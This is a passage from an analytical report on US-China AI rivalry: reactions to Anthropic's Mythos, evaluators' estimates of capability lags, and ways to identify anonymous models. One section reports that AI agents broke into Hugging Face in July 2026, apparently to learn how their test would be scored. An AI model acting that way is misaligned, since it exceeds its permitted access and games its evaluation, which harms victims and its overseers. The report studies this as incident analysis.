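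Chinese ministries did not confirm any of this. The Foreign Ministry referred questions elsewhere, and the Commerce Ministry did not reply. The Commerce Ministry had publicly threatened "all necessary measures", but it was responding to American threats of sanctions over distillation. In a statement presented in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that developers in both countries commonly use the technique.

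The Business Times quotes one Chinese expert by name, Wu Xinbo, who directs a centre for American studies at Fudan University in Shanghai. He said concern was growing about American AI companies because they could collect customers' data and share it with the US government or military. This is different from the fear of a cyber weapon, and Wu is an academic, not a government spokesman.

The change between May and August may mean that Chinese officials became more worried, or only that reporters reached officials who were already more worried. The anonymous sources spoke weeks before a planned summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, when Chinese officials had reason to complain about exclusion whatever they thought of the model. The fear is still plausible, since Anthropic had publicly claimed the capability and ruled out a general release.

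Officials have also worried about Chinese models. The Business Times reports that they discussed the risks with Alibaba and other developers. Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster that often signals official thinking, proposed that access to future models depend on how powerful and risky they are. Anthropic had applied much the same principle to Mythos.

### Washington, its allies and other developers

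American officials disagreed. Before the announcement, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company insisted on safeguards in military uses of its models. Fox Business' *White House accuses China of 'industrial-scale' AI technology theft* reports that Anthropic's leaders returned to the White House in April. A public statement about the meeting listed cybersecurity, America's lead in AI and AI safety as shared priorities. By 12 May the National Security Agency, which conducts much of America's electronic espionage, was testing Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026).

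Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, told ChinaTalk that Mythos had made the Trump administration take AI safety more seriously, though senior officials had openly mocked AI safety before. Axios reported that the White House had spent a month debating how to regulate such releases, after denouncing such regulation for more than a year. In June the government went further and briefly controlled foreign access to two newer Anthropic models.

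The administration still aimed to stay ahead. Trump said on 29 July that he did not want restrictions to leave the United States second to China. His spokeswoman Liz Huston talked about widening the gap between America and "the rest of the world", which includes allies as well as rivals.

Commentators outside government were also divided. The Bloomberg editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) praised Anthropic's handling of the release as public-spirited. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argued that the concerns about Mythos gave the American and Chinese governments a reason to begin talks on reducing AI risks. Anthropic itself used the same concerns to argue for a larger American lead.

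Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos itself. In June, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models were only months from greatly accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The warning covered AI models in general and came just after the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 had impressed American developers, so Mythos was probably not the leaders' only concern.

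Google and Microsoft joined Project Glasswing even though they compete with Anthropic. Both maintain software that billions of people use, and they had more to gain from finding its flaws early than from staying away. Outsiders can't infer from their participation whether they believed all of Anthropic's claims.

Chinese developers differed in how they responded to an earlier Anthropic product, the programming tool Claude Code, which the company bars Chinese-controlled firms from using. The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides* relays reports that Ant Financial and ByteDance got around the ban through cloud services, foreign subsidiaries or software that disguises a user's location. Alibaba forbade its staff to use the tool after reports that it contained hidden code for identifying users in China. Ant and ByteDance apparently cared more about access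 to a good tool, while Alibaba cared more about the risk of surveillance.

### Inferring aims from behaviour

All of this assumes that an observer knows the other side's aims. Usually it has to infer them from behaviour, and the same behaviour can fit several aims. Anthropic might have withheld Mythos to protect the public, to charge more for it or to preserve an American lead. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* noted in March that many in Washington considered Anthropic too "woke" to trust, while people in Beijing considered it the most hawkish AI company. Both groups had seen the company impose restrictions, on the American military in one case and on Chinese customers in the other.

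Public statements can mislead as well. In *Macartney to Mar-a-Lago* (Schneider and Chow, 2026), Gewirtz recalls that Mao Zedong dismissed the atom bomb as a paper tiger while China was working hard to build one. A government that belittles a rival's AI system may be trying to match it.

An observer can use Bayes' rule to update its view of an owner's aims from the owner's behaviour. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that the owner of a new system wants dominance, which is below the 40% threshold for building up in the spiral example. Suppose also that owners who want dominance refuse access 95% of the time, and owners who only want security refuse it 60% of the time because they fear theft or misuse. If the owner refuses the observer access, the probability that it wants dominance rises to just over 40% (28.5/70.5). The observer should then build up, even though most owners who refuse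 access in this example do not want dominance. If the owner grants access, the probability falls to about 5%.

The result depends heavily on what the observer expects of a peaceful owner. If it thinks a security-minded owner would also refuse 95% of the time, the refusal gives it no new information and its estimate should stay at 30%. The two sides of the Mythos dispute seem to differ in this expectation. Anthropic sees withholding a dangerous model from companies under Chinese control as an obvious precaution. The officials described in The Business Times apparently expected a company with peaceful intentions to let China use the model for ordinary work. Such a difference can start Jervis's spiral even when neither side is lying.

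A developer's later behaviour helps others judge its aims if that behaviour would work against one of the aims they suspect. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would get access, and reported that the original partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. By October the company was letting security professionals apply to use a later model, Mythos 5.1. This counts against Founder Park's fear that developers would keep their best models for a small circle of customers. It gives Chinese officials much less evidence about Anthropic's aims, because a developer that wanted American dominance would also be happy to equip American defenders.

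An actor can rely less on such guesses by starting with responses that make sense whatever the other side wants. A Chinese hospital, for example, should repair its software whether Anthropic is a protector, a profiteer or an arm of American power.

### One race or several

American officials often describe the United States and China as being in a single race. If both governments want the most capable model above all else, each can assume that the other will respond to a new system by trying to overtake it. In the earlier illustrative game, such expectations lead both developers to race.

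In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) questions the assumption. In testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives nine days after the Mythos announcement, he argued that Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals, research and public services, and were not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He described Chinese developers as running several races: to make models more efficient, to get more people to use them and to build AI into physical machines.

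Chinese developers use designs that activate only part of a model for each piece of text, which saves computing power. They publish the weights of many of their best models, and Chinese models have more downloads on Hugging Face than American ones. The Chinese company Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. According to an essay in American Affairs, perhaps the most influential view of AI in China is that it is a general-purpose technology, much like electricity. On this view, the gains will go largely to those who find good uses for AI, even if others build the strongest models.

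If Chan is right, a new American model that is better at mathematics threatens Chinese aims less than the single-race account implies. B in the action rule is smaller for a government that cares mainly about adoption, so such a government has less reason to start an emergency programme. It might gain more by offering cheap open-weight models to countries that American companies exclude. The Business Times reports that Beijing has offered technology and training to developing economies and helped launch a cooperation group with 29 members.

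But Chan attributes these priorities partly to necessity. American export controls limit China's supply of advanced chips, and its companies have less money than American ones. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. A country that lacks the means to compete for the strongest model will concentrate on efficiency whether or not it wants to lead. China is trying hard to make its own chips, which made up nearly 41% of its AI chip market in 2025. If it succeeds, its government and developers may become more ambitious. DeepSeek and Alibaba already talk about achieving AGI.

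The American side has more than one aim too. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, the host observed that people often cite a race to justify producing more energy and limiting regulation of AI companies. Some of them may care more about these policies than about China.

The reported reaction to Mythos limits how much Chan's argument can reassure Washington. Chinese policymakers may prioritize factory robots over AGI and still fear a foreign model that can break into their banks and power companies. For security, B depends on how vulnerable China is, whatever its developers are trying to build. If the American government treats every Chinese chip factory as part of a bid for AGI, it may provoke a spiral of escalation. But it will be unprepared for Beijing's alarm at an American system if it expects China to ignore frontier AI.

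## Comparing the system with one's own

After an actor tests an unknown system and its own best model on the same tasks, it has to work out from the scores how far ahead or behind it is. Evaluators estimate each model's ability from the scores, then convert the abilities into a lag in months. Both steps depend on choices that can change the estimated lag from a few weeks to most of a year.

### From scores to ability

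If one model solves 97% of a set of easy tasks and another solves 99%, the second could be slightly better or far better, and the scores would look much the same either way. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for examinations, addresses this by estimating the difficulty of each task as well as the ability of each model.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, uses this approach to compare American and Chinese models. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) treated models as students and tasks as exam questions. A task that only the strongest models solve must be hard, and a model that solves hard tasks must be able. A statistical program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once. If θ is a model's ability and δ is a task's difficulty, the probability that the model solves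 the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance. When ability is higher by 1, the chance is 73%.

CAISI reports its results on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. With R for the model's rating and D for the task's difficulty on that scale, the formula becomes

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − R)/400))

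A model rated 400 points above a task's difficulty has 10 to 1 odds of solving it, or a 91% chance. At 200 points the odds are about 3 to 1, or 76%. A 400-point increase multiplies the odds by ten, not the probability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes it as a tenfold jump in the probability of solving a task, but a model that already solves half its tasks can't solve ten times as many.

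CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times those of DeepSeek's model. If DeepSeek's model has a 10% chance of solving it, GPT-5.5 should have a 61% chance. If DeepSeek's model has a 95% chance, GPT-5.5 should have a 99.6% chance, so a test made up of such easy tasks would barely separate them.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue that explicit statistical models, which can also estimate how hard each task is, make benchmark results more accurate and reliable. But CAISI's version gives each AI model a single level of ability, which assumes that a model good at mathematics is equally good at breaking into computers. CAISI partly allows for this by fitting a separate scale for cyber tasks.

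### From a score gap to months

If the frontier gains 15 points a year on some index and a rival's model is 10 points below it, the rival is 10/15 of a year behind, or 8 months. The same gap is 12 months if the frontier gains 10 points a year, and 6 months if it gains 20.

The slope depends on which models the evaluator uses to draw the trend. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the trend lines start with OpenAI's o1, the first frontier model that reasoned through problems before answering. If progress had been slower before o1, a line that included earlier models would be flatter, and every lag would look longer.

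Evaluators can measure the lag without the trend line by finding the earliest leading model that scored at least as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag of open-weight models this way. The result can jump because developers release models at intervals. Suppose the leading country releases a model that scores 150 in January and another that scores 160 in July. If a rival's model scores 149 in August, it is seven months behind. If it scores 151, it is only one month behind, because no model before July did as well. Yet its gap to the July model shrinks only from 11 points to 9.

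A lag measured this way also grows by a month every month until the rival releases something better. If a developer releases a new model every four months, and each is four months behind on the day it comes out, the developer will always be between four and eight months behind.

Leaving out a system can change the answer as much as using a different slope. In the example, if the July model were available only to selected customers and the evaluator ignored it, the model scoring 151 would seem to lead. CAISI's main comparison in May 2026 covered publicly released models. Its July assessment of GLM-5.2 also gave results for Claude Mythos Preview, to which Anthropic had restricted access. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, which tests how well models turn software flaws into working attacks. That was 19 percentage points below GPT-5.5 and 36 below Mythos Preview.

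### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, published on 30 September 2025, compared R1, an updated R1 and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1, the best of the three DeepSeek models. CAISI also found that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 at a similar level of performance.

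In November CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the most capable Chinese model so far. It solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. In one of the two mathematics tests it beat GPT-5, 93.1% to 91.8%. CAISI did not express the gap between the two models in months. It called Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The two Chinese models tied on Cybench, which fits that description better than their results on CVE-Bench, another cyber test, where Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% and V3.1 scored 36.7%.

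On 1 May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by about eight months. It ran the model on servers it rented, using the settings DeepSeek recommends, and tested it on nine benchmarks in five fields. To estimate abilities, CAISI combined results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models, giving each field equal weight. These are some of the scores.

| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
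|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (software, unpublished) | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 46% | – | 63% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| Estimated rating | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 | 999 ± 27 | 1,260 ± 28 |

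In DeepSeek's own results, its model was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. In CAISI's results, it was level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. The model did better than Opus 4.6 in mathematics and was one point behind it in science, but it fell well behind on hacking challenges, PortBench and the abstract puzzles. An evaluator could therefore use accurate scores to report a lag of either two months or eight, depending on the tasks chosen.

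The stated margins of error do not cover this choice. If 460 points correspond to eight months, the frontier gains about 58 points a month, so the 28-point margin of error on DeepSeek's rating equals only about two weeks of progress.

CAISI's assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, dated 8 July, found that its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. On cyber tasks it performed similarly to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The measured overall gap between China and the United States had narrowed by two months since May, but this may partly reflect a change in the list of tasks, which no longer included ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek had done badly.

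### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of websites and apps that users see). American officials and developers had taken comfort from estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks.

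A week after the release, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI reported different results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran ExploitBench, which contains 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Models earn credit for each stage they reach, from triggering the flaw to running any code they like on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The strongest American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). The American models reached the final stage on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 never reached it.

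The institutes also used The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into completely, which they estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models had done so in six and seven. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had no defenders, so, as TechInformed points out, the success doesn't show how reliably the model could attack real companies.

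The institutes did not name the American models, so the gap between 32% and 76% doesn't show how many months Kimi K3 was behind. CAISI's earlier results allow a rough estimate. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, had scored 40.7% on ExploitBench, so Kimi K3 was probably at least three months behind on this test. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which CAISI had found comparable in cyber ability to a model from February. That suggests a lag of no more than about five months. The two sets of results may not be strictly comparable, since GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% in the earlier one.

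The results don't contradict Kimi K3's high general rankings, which are based on different tasks. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained the model on answers from Anthropic's models, whose safety filters block advanced hacking requests. This suggestion relies on a disputed allegation of distillation.

### Why the estimates differ

GLM-5.2 is a convenient test case because several evaluators have measured how far it lags behind the frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and several simulated networks.

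| Measure | Comparable earlier model | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Cyber tasks (CAISI) | Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | about 4 months |
| Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| The Last Ones (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

AISI regards the simulated networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. They may also measure more than hacking skill. A model can get stuck in a network because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan, and the number of steps completed doesn't show which. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so on its figures the gap has narrowed.

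Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index of general capability. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. At the long-run rate of 15 points a year, 8 points would be more than six months, so the size of the lag depends on whether one uses that rate or the dates when earlier models reached the same score. The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

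Epoch and AISI measured the gap between open and closed models, while CAISI measured the gap between Chinese and American ones. The two gaps are similar because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but they would diverge if an American company released a leading open-weight model or a Chinese company kept its best model closed.

Public leaderboards tend to show smaller gaps. According to reports cited by The Korea Times, including one from Stanford, China appears to be erasing the American lead this year. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) describes a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis of LiveBench, a test of questions and puzzles. In early October the best Chinese model scored 81.1 and the best American one 83.4, a difference of about 3%, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year.

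Percentages like these can shrink without the weaker model catching up. For example, if two models stay 200 rating points apart while both improve, the stronger one solves 76% of the tasks on a test when the weaker one solves 50%, so the weaker score is 34% lower. When the weaker one solves 90%, the stronger one solves 97%, and the weaker score is only 7% lower. This may account for some of the change on LiveBench.

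Leaderboards such as Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, have a different problem. A percentage of a rating has no natural meaning and can't be read as a share of the leader's ability. If the leader's rating is 1,500 and a rival's is 3% lower, at 1,455, people should prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to both ratings would leave their preferences the same but reduce the difference to less than 2%.

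By late November the reported gap was growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave Artificial Analysis index scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It suggested that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind because of tighter controls on chips and distillation and stronger American releases. Part of the gap may come from a recent change to the index, which added tests on which Chinese models did slightly worse.

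Actors need to know different things, so cyber results or prices may be more useful to them than a single overall number. AISI found that solving the same tasks cost $6.12 per task with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Opus 4.6. Some customers will accept a model that is a few months old at the lower price.

All these lags were measured on past models. GLM-5.2 matched February's American models four months later, but a Chinese model might not match April's as quickly. AISI makes this point about Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which produced some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. A measured lag is therefore only a starting point for forecasting how long a lead will last.

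### A government grading its rival

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. When it published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI therefore has a stake in the result. It also chose the tasks and keeps some of them secret, so Chinese developers can't check whether the tasks are fair.

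CAISI keeps test tasks secret because published benchmark questions and their answers can end up in the web text used to train a model. The model may then score well by recalling answers, whether or not its developer intended this. CAISI also says it chose its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones that made DeepSeek V4 Pro look good.

The scores only weakly support the suspicion that DeepSeek's model had memorised answers. The model solved 74% of the public SWE-Bench tasks but scored only 44% on the unpublished PortBench. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini shows almost the same drop, from 73% to 41%. PortBench may be harder or test a different skill, since models have to translate whole programs from one programming language to another.

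CAISI took some care to test Chinese models fairly. It reproduced the developers' scores on at least one public test to check that it was running their models properly. On the mathematics tests, it gave GLM-5.2 a prompt supplied by Z.ai; scores were 5–10% lower without it. Some of CAISI's findings were awkward for American companies. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs.

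The American government can benefit from making the gap look either large or small. A large gap supports Lutnick's claim of dominance, while a small one supports spending more and regulating less. *China's AI runs on American chips*, by 80,000 Hours, reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued that every month counted because the United States was "only six to nine months ahead". The article puts the lag at about six and a half months, based on dozens of tests. China prefers another figure, the 3% gap on LiveBench, which the state newspaper China Daily reported in October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

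Joint testing with Britain makes deliberate bias in CAISI's work less likely, but Britain is a close American ally. Stronger evidence comes from Epoch AI, a private organisation that uses different benchmarks and also finds Chinese and other open-weight models months behind. The size of the lag is in doubt, but a lag of some months in released models is fairly well established.

Better measurement might not settle the political argument. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be to slow down safely, and none had a clear answer. Qian argues that many Americans fear China is catching up because of its engineers, electricity and data, even when benchmarks consistently put its models behind. Someone with that fear can accept that China is eight months behind and still think the gap is too small.

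### Released and internal models

Every lag above compares models that outsiders could use or that a developer had agreed to let them test. To find the lag between internal models, an observer would also need to know each side's deployment lag. If the follower's released model is L months behind, the leader holds its models back for *a* months and the follower holds its own back for *b* months, then the follower's internal lag is

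L + *a* − *b*

If a follower's released systems test as eight months behind the leader's, the actual gap could be twelve months or four, depending on how long each side waits before release. It is twelve months if the leader waits five months and the follower waits one, and four months if the leader waits one month and the follower waits five.

The two governments also have access to different versions of the models. CAISI tested Mythos Preview and other American models with some of their safeguards switched off, but it could test only the released versions of Chinese models. If Chinese developers have stronger unreleased models, the US government will overestimate its lead. Chinese evaluators who test the public versions of American models will run into safety filters on hacking tasks, and may underestimate what those models can do without the filters.

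Even a good test of a released model shows only the minimum its developer can build. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models it tested, because it did not spend time adapting its methods to get the best out of them. A developer can also make a model weaker on purpose. In October 2026 Moonshot launched an upgraded Kimi model and deliberately limited its ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). If that model does badly in the next round of cyber tests, Moonshot's engineers may still be able to build something considerably more dangerous.

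## Independent analysis of the system

CAISI could estimate how far DeepSeek and Z.ai lagged because it knew who had built their models and could run the models itself. An actor that has just discovered an unknown system may not know who built it or be able to run it. How much the actor can learn depends mostly on its access to the system. It may hold the system's weights, be able to query it, have only the owner's claims, or see only traces of what the system has done.

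### What each level of access allows

An analyst who has the weights can examine and test the model as much as they like without the owner watching. They can also compare the weights with those of other published models to see whether one derives from another. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) notes that comparing weights is far more reliable than comparing answers, because a model's weights stay fixed while its answers vary. But the analyst can't learn from the weights what the developer spent or where all the training data came from, as with DeepSeek's R1.

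An analyst who can only send questions through a service sees the answers and some side information, such as error messages and the number of tokens billed. The owner can add hidden instructions, replace the model at any time or study the questions. According to Baptista, Hunter Alpha's page on OpenRouter warned that the provider logged all prompts and might use them to improve the model. A government laboratory that probed the model would have shown an unknown company what the laboratory wanted to find out.

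A service may not run the model it advertises. The Korea Times reports that in September 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of passing some of their users' requests to Claude. If they did, anyone who tested their models through the companies' own services was partly testing Claude. CAISI avoided this problem with DeepSeek V4 Pro by running the published weights on rented servers.

An owner's published claims about a system are easy to get, but the owner chose which ones to publish. Traces of activity, such as the logs of a break-in, show that a system did something at least once, but they rarely show who built it or how often it fails.

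### Hunter Alpha

Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 11 March 2026, free to use and with no developer named. It told Reuters reporters it was a Chinese model trained mainly in Chinese, on data up to May 2025. When they asked who had made it, it replied that it knew only its name, its size and how much text it could process at once.

Many developers suspected that DeepSeek had made Hunter Alpha. DeepSeek's chatbot gave the same May 2025 date. Hunter Alpha's page listed a trillion parameters and a context window (the amount of text a model can work with at once) of a million tokens, and Chinese media expected similar figures for DeepSeek's unreleased V4. Daniel Dewhurst, an AI engineer, thought the model's reasoning style was probably the strongest clue, because it is hard to disguise.

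Umur Ozkul, who runs independent benchmark tests, disagreed. He found that Hunter Alpha handled tokens differently from DeepSeek's existing models and showed signs of a different architecture, and concluded that it was probably not V4. On 18 March, Xiaomi's AI team said Hunter Alpha was an early test build of its own MiMo-V2-Pro. The Standard reported that, by the team's count, users had already run more than a trillion tokens through it.

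Many models could share the clues that misled people. Xi (2026), in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, found in August that 48 of the 422 models listed on OpenRouter had exactly the same context window as Hunter Alpha. The rumours about V4 had people thinking of DeepSeek, so each match seemed to confirm it. The reasoning style may have resembled DeepSeek's because Luo Fuli, who runs Xiaomi's team, had helped build R1 at DeepSeek and brought her methods with her.

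### Identifying a model from its answers

Model fingerprinting replaces such guesses with measurements. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked 94 models to answer 96 simple requests, such as "Name a smell", in one word, and repeated each request eight times. The models mostly gave the same few popular answers, but each also gave unusual answers that it tended to repeat, such as "petrichor" where most models said "lavender".

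To identify a model, Parikh puts the questions to it and compares its answers with each candidate's record. Suppose a candidate has answered a question N times, *n* of those times with the word just received. V is the number of different answers all the candidates have given to that question, plus one. The estimated probability that this candidate would give the word is

(*n* + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)

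Suppose the model's answer is "petrichor", and V is 20. A candidate that gave this answer six times out of eight gets 6.1/10, or 61%. A candidate that never gave it gets 0.1/10, or 1%. The answer multiplies the odds of the first candidate over the second by 61. Adding 0.1 prevents a single unexpected answer from ruling a candidate out. Parikh multiplies each candidate's probabilities across all the questions (in practice by adding their logarithms) and picks the candidate with the highest total.

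The exact model could be identified 54.5% of the time from 10 answers, 78.2% from 20 and 92.5% from 40. A random guess would be right 1.1% of the time. Accuracy fell by 6 to 16 percentage points when the model was instructed to be a helpful assistant or to call itself Ava in a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's message.

Parikh then checked 96 services that offered 13 open-weight models, and 92 matched the model they advertised. One service that claimed to run Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was apparently running Google's Gemma 4. Two of its three answers identified the model as Gemma 4, and the token counts it billed matched Gemma 4's exactly. The provider maintained that it was serving Llama but did not address the token counts. Another service offered Kimi K2.5 but answered like the older Kimi K2, probably because its reasoning was off. A mismatch can therefore result from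 a different setting as well as a different model.

More seriously for anyone facing an unknown system, the method can identify only models it has already sampled, so it matches a new model to the most similar one in its records. In March 2026 nobody outside Xiaomi could have had a record of MiMo-V2-Pro's answers, so the result would have been some other model, perhaps with a high score.

Identifying a model's family is harder than checking whether a service runs the model it claims to run. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) sampled 165 models and assigned them to the right family 59.5% of the time, when chance would give 18.4%. It also tested whether services ran the models they claimed to run. With the threshold set so that false alarms and missed substitutions were equally common, each occurred 7.3% of the time. That is accurate enough to justify a closer look at a flagged service,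 but an analyst who checked 1,000 honest services would still wrongly flag about 73.

Some AI models can recognise other models' writing. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), three leading models almost always recognised texts from the three big American developers but rarely recognised texts from eight others. Claude Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. It did much better on older models, probably because their names and writing had had more time to spread through the web.

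### Counting tokens

Ozkul's clue, the handling of tokens, is useful because the owner can't easily hide it. Before a model reads a message, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens. Developers often use one tokenizer for a whole family of models, and different tokenizers split the same text differently. Services report the number of tokens because they charge by the token.

Suppose a service adds *s* tokens of hidden instructions to every message, and its tokenizer splits message *u* into T(*u*) tokens. The service reports *s* + T(*u*). If a second service uses the same tokenizer but adds *r* hidden tokens, the difference between their reports is

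(*s* + T(*u*)) − (*r* + T(*u*)) = *s* − *r*

The message drops out, so the difference should be the same for every message, long or short. If it varies, the tokenizers probably differ.

Xi applied this test to Ox Alpha on 23 August, three days before Z.ai identified it. Ox Alpha reported exactly 75 tokens more than Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 on every text in the main set. One unrelated model, from the Chinese developer StepFun, also differed by 75 on short questions, but by 69 to 77 on longer texts. Three unrelated models would have passed the test if Xi had used only short questions, but only the two GLM models passed with long texts included.

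Xi also compared Ox Alpha's published settings with OpenRouter's catalogue. Of the 422 models, six had the same context window and limit on answer length. Of these, only GLM-5.3 also matched on other settings, such as the kinds of input accepted. Xi therefore identified the right developer and version, but not the variant, GLM-5.3-Flash. The measurements had dates, but Xi had not publicly recorded a prediction before the reveal, and other testers had already noticed the constant difference in token counts.

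One success doesn't establish how often the method works. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes a test of token counts that was perfect on the cases used to develop it. The test could judge only half of the new cases, and it recognised only half of the related pairs among those. Owners can also falsify the counts. In one of Xi's experiments, a service claimed to run a GLM model but ran a Kimi model and changed the token counts to match GLM's. Only the model's statements about its identity revealed the swap.

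Xi lists 20 anonymous releases in 2025 and 2026, one of which had stayed anonymous for more than eight months. The method allows an analyst to conclude that the maker can't be identified, which would have been the right conclusion to draw from much of the evidence about Hunter Alpha.

### Identifying the maker from traces

After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face had only its logs as evidence and could not question the system that had attacked it. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without naming the system's developer.

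On 20 July, four days after the disclosure and a week after the attack had ended, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI could check records of its agents' activity that Hugging Face could not, but until 20 July each company had only part of the evidence.

Outside investigators mainly added information about the attack's scale and motive. On 26 August METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR examined the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, and thought they had mostly wanted to understand how the test they were taking would be scored. No victim could have identified this motive from its own logs, because a break-in looks much the same whether the intruder wants secrets or a higher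 test score.

Attribution succeeded here because the developer recognised its own system and said so. A government whose secret system had escaped might recognise it just as quickly but keep quiet. The victim would then have to rely on intelligence services or on mistakes in the system's design, and might blame the wrong country in the meantime.

### Britain's tests of Claude Mythos Preview

Everyone knew that Anthropic had made Mythos Preview, but what the model could do was an open question. Anthropic let Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) test it, and the institute's report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, is an example of what a friendly state can learn from such access.

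AISI began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. On the harder ones, it gave each model five attempts on average and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

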